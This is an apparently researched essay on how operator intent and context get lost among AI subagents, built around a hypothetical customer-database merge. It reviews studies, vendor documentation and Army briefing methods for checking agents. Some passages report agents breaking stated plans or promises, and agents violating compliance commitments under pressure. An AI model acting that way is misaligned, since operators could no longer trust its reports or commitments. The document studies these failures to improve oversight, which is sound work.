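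The count of values read from other agents can also overstate coordination because it includes accidental reads. In the run with 659838 and 861298, the other two agents had unrelated problems and happened to save their answers under the same name, `eighth_term`. One of them had saved 52 but read back 77, which counts as reading another agent's value. It noted that the stored value was wrong, rightly ignored it and submitted 52. In a version with different wording, such accidents accounted for most of the apparent coordination by GPT-5 nano.

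### A score that assumes understanding

In *Communication to Completion*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a direct measure of understanding called the *alignment factor*, based on research into shared mental models. They simulate a software team of one manager and 4 to 16 workers, all AI agents, who spend simulated hours working, sending messages and holding meetings. Each agent has an alignment factor for each task, which starts at 0.3 and can rise to 1.

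An agent's progress is the number of hours it works multiplied by a factor. When the agent receives a message, the simulator rates how relevant and usable the message is and how well it fills gaps in the agent's knowledge, then adds between 0 and 0.5 to the factor. Ten hours of work counts as three hours of progress at a factor of 0.3 and six at 0.6.

Lu and colleagues use the factor to study how understanding affects efficiency, but the simulator builds that effect in. It multiplies each agent's hours by its factor, so an agent with a higher factor gets more done. The factor also can't fall. If the manager tells a Meridian worker that legal holds no longer matter, the message can't lower the score, even though the worker now understands the job less well.

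This assumption may be reasonable for studying when a meeting is worth the time it takes. Lu and colleagues find, for example, that agents that account for the time spent communicating can finish complex jobs sooner than agents that talk freely. But the factor reflects an assumption built into the simulation about the messages an agent has received. Finding out whether the agent understood them would require examining its later decisions.

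### Sending, reading and acting

An agent can fail to read its partner's message, read it too late, or read it in time and still carry on as before. The point of failure differs between experiments, partly because their harnesses deliver information differently.

In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, an agent had to run a command to read its messages. Claude Opus 4.8 agents usually sent a message before they changed any code. But they checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work, so about a third of messages went unread. Only 21% to 23% of messages reached the other agent's context before that agent made its first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the other agent had finished.

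Late reading was only part of the problem. On contradictory pairs, the agents reached a specific agreement in 59% of conversations, such as which names to use or who would edit what. But 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. In some of them, the agents understood the design in the same way but hadn't settled who would write it, so both wrote it into the same function, with small differences in variable names or quotation marks.

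When agents had their partner's requirement, they named one agent to edit the disputed code in 85% of their conversations on contradictory pairs, and conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to fewer than one in five. An operator could make this discussion unnecessary by assigning the disputed part in the directive.

Khatua and colleagues had avoided the problem of unread messages by automatically putting every message into the partner's context. Their agents still did no better with messages than without. Nearly three-quarters of the failures they reviewed involved an agent that ignored a stated plan or broke its own promise. Their models were older, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but these results give little reason to expect faster delivery to be enough.

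Agents could readily use information in the shared store, but they often failed to save it there or check for it. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing number in the store in advance, all four models they tested found it and almost always gave the right answer. One of the four was Claude Sonnet 5, whose agents seldom made progress in the main study because they rarely saved their own half of the information. Without the instruction to check again, about three-quarters of GPT-6 Astra's agents never saved their half either, and none listed the store's contents again after their partner had saved something. In 501 runs, a listing of the store showed an agent an entry that another had written, and in 493 of those runs an agent then read another's entry.

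The difference probably lies in what the agent had to do with the information. An agent can put a missing number straight into a calculation it is already doing, but a partner's plan may require it to abandon a design, leave a function alone or wait. On Meridian, an agent can enter a customer's new address when it receives it, but may have to undo a day's merging if it learns that its partner uses a different standard for duplicates.

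## Where context is lost in systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the text each agent received. In a commercial product, the harness and the orchestrator determine this, and an operator who doesn't check may never find out what was left out.

Suppose the company does the Meridian job in Claude Code. On Monday, an employee discusses it with the main agent, mentions that some customers are suing the company and that their records mustn't change, and then gives the directive. The main agent starts three subagents, one for each region.

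### What reaches a subagent

An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts without the earlier conversation, so it learns about the lawsuit only if the main agent mentions it. According to Anthropic, it also starts without the main conversation's automatic memory. If the main agent had saved a note in that memory last month that the company prefers the newest address, the subagents wouldn't have it.

The employee can guarantee that a particular subagent runs by typing its name after an @ sign, but the message still goes to the main agent, which writes the subagent's prompt.

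Subagents can start subagents of their own, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, so a detail may have to survive three retellings. If each retelling included the lawsuit nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would reach the bottom layer only 73% of the time. (The 90% is an invented figure, for illustration.)

Standing project instructions reach subagents differently, because the harness loads them directly. But developers can now make their own subagents skip most of these instructions, much as two built-in kinds already do. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has the instructions when it reads the results. This works for some rules but not for others, such as a rule that two records with the same tax number are duplicates even if the names differ. A subagent that searches for duplicates without this rule may leave out such pairs. The main agent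 can reject wrong pairs on the subagent's list, but it can't tell from the list that others are missing.

In Codex, a subagent inherits the limits on what it may touch, including any permission the user has changed during the session. Unless the user specifies otherwise, it also inherits the model, the connections to outside tools and the packaged instructions called skills, according to OpenAI. None of these settings describes what the operator wants.

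Users have tried to find out whether subagents also receive the parent's conversation. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user compared two computers with the same setup. On one, 360 subagents that started from an old, long session used 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance as 352 subagents that ran in a new session on the other. A second user had Codex examine its own source code and reported that a subagent receives the parent's conversation by default, without some of the reasoning and tool records. OpenAI hasn't confirmed these findings in the thread. If the findings are right, an operator who moves a directive from Codex to Claude Code may need to write more into it.

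In Claude Code, the main agent can now start a fork that has a copy of the conversation on its own initiative. One of the three Meridian subagents could therefore have information about the lawsuit that the other two lack.

These rules change quickly. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documentation, forks started by the main agent were still experimental, and subagents could nest five layers deep. An operator who has worked out what subagents inherit would have to check again after an update.

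### While the subagents work

Even subagents with identical prompts can see different things. Claude Code gives most subagents a snapshot of the code repository taken when they start, so one that starts on Tuesday may get a different snapshot from one that started on Monday. If a clerk corrects an address in a database on Tuesday, a subagent that read the record on Monday still has the old address.

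Permissions can also leave subagents with different information. When a subagent asks to use a tool, the employee can refuse that one request without stopping the subagent. If the employee won't let the northern subagent open a folder of court orders, it carries on without them, though the southern one may already have read them. If the employee instead approves the request for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies the approval to every agent in the session, including the main one, even if the employee meant to let only one subagent open the folder.

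Context can also be lost in long jobs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces much of the history with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. Each Claude Code subagent has its own window and compacts separately, so two that began with the same text may later be working from different summaries. The harness also summarises the main agent's history, and if that summary leaves out the lawsuit, the main agent can't pass it on to a subagent that starts on Thursday.

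The operator may then change the task. Suppose that on Wednesday the company decides to leave closed accounts alone, and the employee tells the main agent. The main agent has to work out which subagents this affects and message each one. A Claude Code subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as an ordinary instruction. OpenAI says its programming interface for developers has separate actions for queuing a message, assigning more work and interrupting an agent. Queuing a message doesn't start a new turn, so a subagent that has already finished won't act on the change until something starts it again. By then it may have merged some closed accounts.

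The employee could instead open one subagent's transcript in Claude Code and type the change there. Only that subagent would receive the change, so somebody would still have to tell the other two. If the subagent mentioned the change in its final report, the main agent would receive the report under a header stating that any instructions in it are the subagent's own words and carry no authority from the user. The header is a sensible precaution, because a subagent may have read a web page with planted instructions, but it also gives the main agent a reason to discount a genuine change of plan.

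In OpenAI's interface, any agent can request a list of the other agents that includes the last task each one received. Agents can learn more about each other from this than from Claude Code's list of names, but it doesn't show how each agent interpreted its task.

Finally, subagents usually return only a summary of their work. OpenAI recommends this because a main agent works less reliably when its context fills up with test logs and notes. But if the northern subagent keeps each customer's newest address, the southern one keeps the oldest, and both report only how many records they merged, the main agent has no way to notice the difference.

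### Yan's Flappy Bird example

Some developers thought these losses serious enough to avoid multi-agent designs. One was Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined an agent asked to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine them.

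Yan recommended giving each subagent the full record of what earlier agents did. He thought sending both subagents the original request wouldn't be enough, because the main agent has usually had a longer conversation with the user and looked things up before deciding how to divide the work.

Even then, the bird and the background might have completely different visual styles, since neither subagent can see the other's work. Yan explained that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a bird has to draw it in some style, even if nobody asked it to choose one. On Meridian, an agent that merges two records has to keep one of the customer numbers, and it may not treat this as a choice worth reporting. Giving agents more background at the start doesn't prevent such clashes if nobody has made the decision yet.

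The divided pairs in *The Specification Gap* later failed in much the same way as the agents in the Flappy Bird thought experiment, which Yan admitted might seem contrived. However, the pairs' instructions had pushed them toward different choices.

Yan also described coding products from 2024, many of which had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file accordingly. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous and made the wrong edit. By 2025, according to Yan, products more often had one model decide on the edit and make it.

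Yan concluded that developers should by default rule out any design in which agents lack each other's context or make conflicting decisions. His simplest alternative was a single agent that works through the whole task in order. On a very long task, that agent fills its context window, so Yan suggested using a second model to compress the history into its important details and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right. A single agent avoids losing context between agents, but compression may still drop the lawsuit from its history.

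### Delegation in Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), published one day after Yan's post, describes a product that does use several agents. A lead agent plans a search, starts subagents that search the web at the same time, and combines what they find.

At first the lead agent could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Subagents often misread these or repeated one another's searches. In one case, a subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. All three investigations fit the instruction, but it didn't specify which part each subagent should cover.

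Anthropic responded by teaching the lead agent to give each subagent more detailed instructions, including an objective, a format for its results, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. Anthropic also added rules about effort, because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The rules specify one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison.

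The boundaries mainly stop subagents from duplicating work or leaving gaps. They don't convey any of the operator's wishes that the lead agent doesn't know about. On Meridian, the lead agent could assign every region precisely and still leave out the lawsuit.

On Anthropic's own research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. This compares a team with a single agent, so it doesn't measure the gain from better delegation. Anthropic doesn't report how often subagents misread their tasks before or after the change. It doesn't give the underlying scores either, so the improvement could be from 10 to 19 or from 50 to 95.

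Much of the multi-agent system's advantage may have come from doing more work. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The comparison therefore supports using several agents for broad searches, but it is weak evidence that the subagents understood what the user wanted. Stronger evidence would require a comparison with a single agent allowed to use as many tokens, and a test of unstated wishes.

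The system also had limits that matter for Meridian. The lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so it couldn't correct them as they worked. The subagents also couldn't coordinate with one another. Anthropic judged most coding tasks a poor fit for such a system at the time, because they have fewer parts that agents can do separately and agents weren't yet good at coordinating while they worked.

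### Why reading is easier to divide than writing

Yan and Anthropic disagreed less than their titles suggest, because Anthropic's subagents mostly read, while Yan worried about subagents that build things. OpenAI likewise recommends starting with parallel agents for exploring, testing and summarising, and being more careful when several agents edit code at once.

When two subagents read the same customer record, the company pays twice, but the record doesn't change. If they reach different conclusions, the main agent receives both and can compare them and check the record before anything happens. Disagreements are harder to contain when subagents write. Once the northern subagent has merged a customer's records under one rule, other agents may build on the result, and if the southern subagent has used another rule, the database will contain records merged under conflicting rules.

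Mistakes are also usually easier to fix when agents only read information than when they change it. The two subagents that both researched supply chains in 2025 wasted money and left a gap, but the lead agent could have sent another subagent to fill it. If agents merge records by mistake, the records are hard to separate.

Still, an agent that reads makes decisions too. A subagent that searches for duplicates has to apply some standard for what counts as one, and the lead agent receives only the pairs that met it. Dividing the reading on Meridian is safer if each subagent also reports its standard and its doubtful cases. As a related precaution, Anthropic recommends that subagents save large results in full and send the lead agent a short reference. The lead agent can then consult the original instead of relying on a summary.

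How someone divides the work also affects how much context needs passing on. Anthropic recommends splitting work only where the parts need little of the same context, such as research on markets in Asia and in Europe. Meridian's three regions seem to meet this standard except when a customer moves from one to another, because the work on both regions then needs the same context about that customer.

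### One agent that writes

By April 2026, Yan had partly changed his mind. Cognition was selling products that used several agents, and in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) recommended designs in which many agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. He still thought his original objection applied to groups of agents that all write at once, and he called loosely organised swarms "mostly a distraction".

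The design that worked best for Cognition pairs its coding agent, Devin, with a reviewing agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests, and Cognition classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. The two agents go back and forth until they have fixed most of the bugs before a person looks at the code.

Yan had earlier told developers to share as much context as possible, but this pair did best when the reviewer started without the coding agent's context. He suggests two reasons. A model makes worse decisions as its context grows, and the coding agent may have been working for hours. The reviewer also hasn't read the user's instructions, so it is freer to question something the coding agent accepted, such as a request to build a feature insecurely.

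A reviewer with no context is good at finding mistakes that show in the work, but it can't tell when the work goes against a wish that appears nowhere in it. It might object to a merge that loses a telephone number, but not to one that keeps the oldest address, because it doesn't know that the company prefers the newest. The reviewer can also be wrong about what the user wants, so Yan says the coding agent must use what it knows of the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on. This leaves the coding agent to judge whether its own understanding of the task is right.

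Yan also argues that two agents on the same model don't share a bias the way one person doing both jobs would, because their behavior depends on their contexts. Different contexts probably help. But Mehta found that most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors recurred across separate runs, so a second agent on the same model may miss some of the same things.

In another design, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Cognition found it best to send the stronger model the cheaper one's full context, along with a broad question such as "what should I do?" A narrow question leaves the cheaper model to decide what matters, which is what it needed help with. The design worked well when both models were strong. When Cognition's own smaller model did the work, it often misjudged when to consult the stronger one.

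For larger jobs, Devin can now act as a manager that starts other Devins and coordinates them. Yan reports several problems that took separate work to fix:

- Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well.
- Agents assumed that the agents they had started knew what they knew.
- Agents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the others unless Cognition did extra work to make this happen.

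The second problem is that agents can be mistaken about what the others know. A manager that wrongly believes its subagents know about the lawsuit won't mention it, even though they need that information. Cognition is still working on the third arrangement, in which a manager directs other Devins. Yan describes it as a promising product that still needs improvement, whereas he presents the reviewer as something that works. The arrangement also seems to go beyond his advice, since the Devins under the manager carry out parts of the job and presumably write code for them.

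On Meridian, three subagents could search the regions for duplicates and legal holds while one agent did all the merging. That agent would apply the same address rule throughout and see both records of a customer who had moved. It might still choose the wrong rule, but the company could then correct one consistent mistake. The merging would take longer, and the agent's context would fill up sooner than if three agents had shared the work.

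### How common these failures are

None of these accounts shows how often subagents misread what an operator wants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cognition all sell agents and choose which cases to publish, so they have a reason to describe problems they have solved and leave out those that might put customers off. The accounts could still be true, and a company that warns that its own product is unsuitable for some work is speaking against its immediate interest. The three companies give similar advice about reading and writing, but they may have influenced one another, since Yan cites Anthropic's post. Their agreement is weaker support than three separate studies would be.

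A source that doesn't sell such agents describes similar problems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written at the Gradient Institute with Australian government support, lists six ways agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all. In one, agents misinterpret messages or lose information when passing it to each other. In another, they make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or are trying to do, as Cognition's managers did. The list is meant to help organisations look for failures in their own systems. It supports the view that these problems aren't peculiar to one company's product, but it doesn't rank them by frequency.

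The published figures also can't be combined, because they measure different things. Cognition counts bugs per pull request, and Anthropic compares scores on a private test. Even with complete records, the failure rate would depend on what is counted. If one of 50 subagents misses a legal hold and the company has to throw away the merged database, the failure rate is 2% per subagent and 100% per job. Most misreadings may never be recorded, because an operator who finds the wrong address in Meridian a year later has little reason to connect it with the agent that chose it.

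## Ways to check several agents before and during a task

The company could look for misreadings on Monday, before any agent has merged a record. Armies have a routine for doing this with people.

### Repeating an order and explaining a plan

The US Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual for commanders and their staffs, describes two briefings that subordinates give their commander. They give the confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order. They give the backbrief after they have had time to plan, and use it to explain their actions from start to finish. *Types of Rehearsals*, an Army training text, calls both briefings "backbriefs". In the first, subordinates repeat what the commander wants and why, and in the second they explain how they will do it.

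In a restatement check, the operator asks each agent, before it acts, what it takes the directive to require and forbid. An agent can answer by copying the directive, as in "Merge the duplicate records in Meridian before Friday and write a report." This confirms only that the directive arrived intact, which is worth knowing if an orchestrator may have rewritten it on the way. It is more useful for the agent to explain how it will carry out the task. If it plans to keep the oldest address and to write to customers whose telephone numbers conflict, the operator can correct both points before a letter goes out.

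Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, describes the backbrief as a check that people can explain the main points in their own words. He recommends giving soldiers a way to confirm that a robot understands its goal and priorities, and to notice later if it diverges from them.

Even a full explanation leaves things out, such as the choice of address, which an agent may not regard as a choice. *Types of Rehearsals* warns that backbriefs find fewer problems than physically going through the plan, yet reports that 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used only backbriefs. Agents can rehearse with far less time and effort than a battalion. The company could copy 20 records into a test database and let each agent merge them.

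Army leaders give their backbriefs one after another and, when there is time, coordinate their plans as they do so. A harness could similarly put each Meridian agent's explanation into the others' contexts, which would give them some mutual awareness. But if B reads A's explanation before writing its own, B may adopt A's address rule, and the company would lose a chance to see that the two had read the directive differently. It is better to collect all three explanations before sharing them.

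### Whether agents do what they have said

A restatement is useful only if it predicts what the agent will do. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry it out. The plan stayed in the agent's context, but the harness didn't enforce it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

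The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1%, for Gemma-4-26B fixing software, to 67.9%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using websites. On simulated household tasks, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an operator. Skipping a step can be sensible, since the agent wrote the plan before it had seen much. The program's verdicts also agreed only modestly with two human judges (0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the judges agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). And an agent that takes steps out of order may still keep a promise to leave held records alone. The result still gives the company a reason to check what an agent does after its plan has been approved.

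How good a plan looks may not predict its success well either. When a model rated the household plans, its ratings barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). However, most kinds of plan averaged above 2.4 out of 3, which left little room for a correlation to appear.

General promises are even less informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents committed to complying before they entered a scenario that pressured them not to, and a judge scored how firm each commitment was. Every agent in every run scored at least 4 out of 5, yet 2.9% to 6.2% of runs ended in a violation, depending on the model. Nothing in the promises distinguished the agents that would break them. The paper suggests that questions about a specific policy might work better, but it does not test this.

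The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in coordination games, where a model can say that the players should take turns but then fail to adapt its own play.

Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that periodically reminding it of its plan could reduce plan violations and improve results, but that a poor plan was worse than no plan. If an agent's restatement is wrong, the operator should therefore replace it with a corrected version, not just note the error.

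The harness can also take over some of the work. When Oota and colleagues had the harness assign the parts of a plan, DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84%. Similarly, a Meridian harness that blocks any merge involving a held record would make the agent's promise unnecessary.

Questioning an agent can change what it does. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), asking models to first judge whether they needed a tool changed their tool use on up to nearly half of the problems. If the company questions only agent A, its answers may be a poor guide to how agents B and C will act, even if all three run on the same model.

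### Questions about cases the directive leaves open

A decision question describes a particular case and asks the agent what it would do. The operator answers the same question separately, preferably before seeing the agents' answers. Shattuck and Woods did much the same with officers, using invented events that the order did not cover.

The answer can be yes or no, or it can be a ranking of several actions, like the one Winner and colleagues used. A ranking takes longer but shows near misses.

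Questions can also cover priorities. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, represents part of an operator's intent as a list of constraints and a ranked list of goals for how the work should be done. The Meridian company might rank accuracy above speed, which would settle many cases that nobody has described. But the ranking may change during the task. Schneider studied people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft and designed events to change their priorities partway through. Meridian might care more about speed on Thursday evening, with half the records left, than it did on Monday.

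An agent asked "Would you merge a record under legal hold?" learns from the question that such holds exist, so it may answer correctly even if it would never have opened the legal-hold field during the task. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence than a right one. The company can avoid giving this hint by putting a held record among the 20 in the test database and watching what the agent does with it.

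To check for mutual awareness, the company would have to ask each agent how the others would decide, then compare these predictions with the others' answers.

### Eight questions about Meridian

Suppose the company writes eight questions, four about what the directive states and four about what it leaves out. It words some of them so that "yes" is the wrong answer, because otherwise an agent that agrees with everything would get full marks.

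| Question | Company | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Should two records for one customer become one record? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does the job include databases other than Meridian? | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Would finishing on Saturday meet the deadline? | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Must you deliver a report? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Would you start merging without a backup? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
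| 6. Would you write to a customer to settle a conflict between two records? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Would you merge a record that is under legal hold? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. If the addresses differ, would you keep the newest? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three agents match the company on the first four questions. On the other four, A and B get only the address right, while C gets everything except the address. A plausible explanation is that C worked out the three wishes that an agent can recover from the database or from ordinary practice. The agents could learn the address only by asking, so C may have guessed it wrong and A and B may have guessed it right.

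| | Questions with the same answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8 of 8 |
| A and C | 4 of 8 |
| B and C | 4 of 8 |
| A and the company | 5 of 8 |
| B and the company | 5 of 8 |
| C and the company | 7 of 8 |

Of the three agents, C matches the company's answers most often, but an operator who saw only the agents' answers would probably suspect it because it disagrees with each of the others on half the questions. A majority vote would give A and B's answer every time and match the company on 5 questions. It would correct C's answer on the address but replace C's correct answers on the backup, the letters and the legal holds with wrong ones.

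The company can use the disagreements as a list of questions to check. The agents differ only on questions 5 to 8, which are also the only ones any agent got wrong, so the company could have settled everything by answering four questions instead of eight. Without C, the comparison would have missed three mistakes, because A and B give the same wrong answers.

The totals also need careful reading, because the four easy questions raise every agent's score. On the four questions about unwritten wishes, C scores 3 and A scores 1. An agent that answered at random would match the company on four of the eight questions on average, so C's lead of 7 to 5 could be luck. The questions also differ in importance. C's mistake about addresses is easy to reverse if the old ones are kept, but merging records that a court may need could put the company in serious trouble.

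After finding the mistakes, the company can add the four answers to the directive and send the same revised text to all three agents. It should then test the agents on new cases, because an agent can repeat an answer it has just read. For example, the company could ask what each agent would do if only one of two duplicate records were under hold, or if the hold had ended yesterday.

### Sorting trial solutions by what they do

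The company had to think of those eight questions itself, but another method finds questions by comparing the agents' own work. The operator has several instances attempt the task separately, runs all the solutions on the same test cases, and groups the solutions that give the same results. If there is more than one group, the operator looks for a test case on which the groups differ and decides which result is right.

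Yang and colleagues' instruction to remove duplicates from a list could produce two groups of programs, one that keeps a single copy of each repeated number and one that deletes every copy. Programs in the same group may look quite different, because they are grouped only by their results. The operator doesn't have to read any of them, and can answer a concrete question ("which of these two lists do you want?") instead of wondering whether the wording was clear. A test case on which two groups give different results also shows where the instruction is ambiguous, which the models in that study often failed to identify.

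Test cases reveal a disagreement only if the different readings produce different results on them. Both kinds of program return the same list when given 1, 2, 3, for example, and a test database in which no customer has two addresses can't reveal a disagreement about addresses. Running more trial solutions also makes a disagreement more likely to show up. If one instance in five would follow a less common reading, five independent solutions will all follow the more common one about a third of the time, and ten will do so about 11% of the time.

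If all the instances misunderstand the task in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the mistake, however many the operator starts. This could be a common problem. In Pu and colleagues' tests, shortened instructions on which every run failed were almost three times as common as those with mixed results. A comparison would expose the mixed results, but it would help where every run failed only if the runs failed in different ways. It can also raise false alarms, for example by separating solutions that keep different customer numbers when the company would accept either rule.

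### Comparing first actions

During the task, the harness can compare the agents' actions without asking them anything, so the comparison doesn't affect their behaviour. Yagubyan recommended comparing the first two tool calls, but these may reveal little about newer models, so an operator would do better to choose when to compare based on what is at stake.

Meridian could check the agents just before the first merge. By then each agent should have made a backup and read the legal-hold field, and the company can see in the log whether it has. The company could also pause all the agents after the first ten merges that involved two addresses and check which addresses they kept.

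The harness should compare each agent's log with a short list of actions the company expects, as well as with the other agents' logs. Even then, the log shows only that an agent read the legal-hold field, and the agent may have mistaken it for a comment.

### Reading the agents' messages

If the agents exchange messages, these may reveal a misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, sort the misunderstandings in human teams into four types, which are easy to illustrate with Meridian:

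- In a *belief contradiction*, one member believes something and another believes the opposite. A thinks the list of duplicates is final and B thinks it is a draft.
- In an *omission*, one member's picture lacks something another knows. A has read a new court order and B hasn't heard of it.
- A *false belief* conflicts with the known facts. B thinks a record is free to merge, but the database marks it as held.
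- An *unsupported belief* has nothing to confirm or contradict it. C thinks the customer has probably moved.

Twenty pairs of people were recorded playing a video game. In each pair, a "spotter" was given written descriptions of objects to find, and a "photographer" had the binoculars needed to see them. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model searched the transcripts and found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair. Most were omissions, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

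Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then used each pair's average over the first three levels to predict its number of discrepancies in the fourth. The correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.56. They point out that this could just mean some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. The averages were also used only to predict further discrepancies, so the result doesn't show that pairs with many of them play badly.

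There is very little evidence that teams with more discrepancies perform worse. One paper compared two teams, and the one with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 for finding objects while the other scored 8. The paper calls this a strong correlation, but with only two teams, the expected order would come up half the time by chance. The paper, which was still under review, also reports that the model detects discrepancies as well as human annotators.

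Applying the method to agents would itself be an experiment. It seems most promising for detecting omissions, which an operator could fix by forwarding a message. The software needs the facts to detect a false belief, and when the belief concerns an unwritten wish, only the operator has them. Three agents that all intend to keep the oldest address may never mention it, so their conversation would show no disagreement. In *CooperBench*, pairs of coding agents also often stated their plans clearly and then acted as if they hadn't, which reading the messages would not have revealed. Some researchers therefore examine actions instead. Lindley and colleagues mention a 2021 method that infers mismatched understanding from what team members do, though only in simulated healthcare, where the researchers had specified the task in advance.

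### Written records of decisions

Agents can also write down each decision that might affect the others, in a file that all of them and the operator can read. In Army rehearsals, this job belongs to a recorder who, according to *FM 6-0*, notes what the participants agree, brings unresolved problems to the commander, and reads back any changes at the end. The staff then issue the changes in writing and make sure absent leaders hear of them. The manual also recommends recording the reasons for a choice of measures, since units have found that those reasons are quickly lost.

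An entry for Meridian might read: "Where two addresses differed, I kept the newer one because mail to the older one had been returned. The company has not confirmed this choice." The reason matters if a later agent finds a customer whose newer address has also had mail returned.

The agents' shared record of decisions should distinguish what the operator has confirmed from what an agent has assumed, because a record improves agreement whether or not the decisions in it are right. If one agent records a guess as though it were a rule, the others will probably follow it. The agents will then agree, and the operator will lose the disagreement that could have revealed the problem.

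Records help only if agents write, read and use them, and agents can neglect any of these steps. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which files of background information made coding agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. That study didn't test records of decisions made during a job, but it suggests that more text doesn't necessarily lead to better work. Lindley and colleagues also suggest adding checkpoints at key moments in the work. For instance, someone at the company could delete outdated entries midweek. An agent can't record a decision it didn't notice making, so the record also needs to be compared with the database occasionally.

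### Wishes that nobody thinks to list

Most of these methods depend on the operator knowing what to ask or look for. Pigeau and McCann argued that no commander could write down their whole intent, and the same limit applies to a list of questions. If the company thinks to ask about legal holds, it could also have mentioned them in the directive, which raises the question of why it shouldn't just write a better directive.

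The written instructions should often say more about what the operator wants, including the answers to the eight questions. But people can recognise a wish more easily than they can list it. An employee might never think to write "don't contact customers" and still object at once to a plan that includes letters. Restatements, trial solutions and rehearsals give the operator cases to react to, including some the operator would not have thought of. They still can't reveal a wish that no agent's behaviour touches on.

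The company is more likely to test the records that matter if it chooses cases where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose 1% of the duplicate pairs in Meridian include a held record. A random sample of 50 pairs has only about a 40% chance of containing one. If the company instead picks pairs with something unusual in any field, such as a hold, a dispute or a very large account, it will certainly include some. The agents' error rate will be higher in this sample than across all pairs, but the company mainly wants to know what they would do to those records.

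A second approach is to make agents ask before any step they can't undo. A list of irreversible actions is much shorter than a list of the operator's wishes, and a harness can enforce it. The evidence is mixed on whether agents will ask if the decision is left to them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tests agents on requests such as cancelling a reservation when more than one may fit the user's description. When agents saw only the first match, they acted about as often as on a clear instruction. When a note warned them, the newest Claude and GPT models mostly asked, and went ahead in 3% to 14% of runs with two matching records. Most earlier models went ahead despite the note.

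The newer models were about equally reluctant when only one record matched, so much of their caution led to unnecessary questions. The rule also protects only against irreversible steps, so an agent that keeps the wrong address but saves the old one elsewhere wouldn't have to ask.

The third reply is to learn from corrections. Each time the company overrules an agent, it can add the case and the reason to the record for later jobs. Agents in *π-BENCH* anticipated a user's wishes better when they had access to earlier sessions with that user. But a correction without a reason can mislead. If an employee says only "don't merge these two", an agent can't tell whether the problem is the customer, the legal hold or the time of day. People may also not explain their corrections often enough, since research cited by Lindley and colleagues has found that they give AI models infrequent and poor feedback.

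### The operator's time

Checking can take so long that the operator might as well do the job. Holder warns that the work of preparing a robot teammate could outweigh its usefulness. *FM 6-0* notes that backbriefs need the fewest resources of any rehearsal and are often the only kind a unit has time for.

Adding agents increases the time needed to check restatements, but not the time needed for decision questions. Suppose the company takes five minutes to write and answer each decision question, and three minutes to read each restatement. Eight questions take 40 minutes whether there are three agents or 50, because software can compare the answers. Reading the restatements takes nine minutes for three agents and two and a half hours for 50. With many agents, the company could read a few restatements, write questions about anything that surprises it, and put them to every agent.

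Whether the questions are worth 40 minutes depends on how long a mistake would take to repair. If there is a 10% chance of a misreading that would take 40 hours to repair, and the questions would catch it half the time, they would save two hours on average. If the repair would take only five hours, they would save only 15 minutes, and the company would do better to let the agents start and then review the first few merges.

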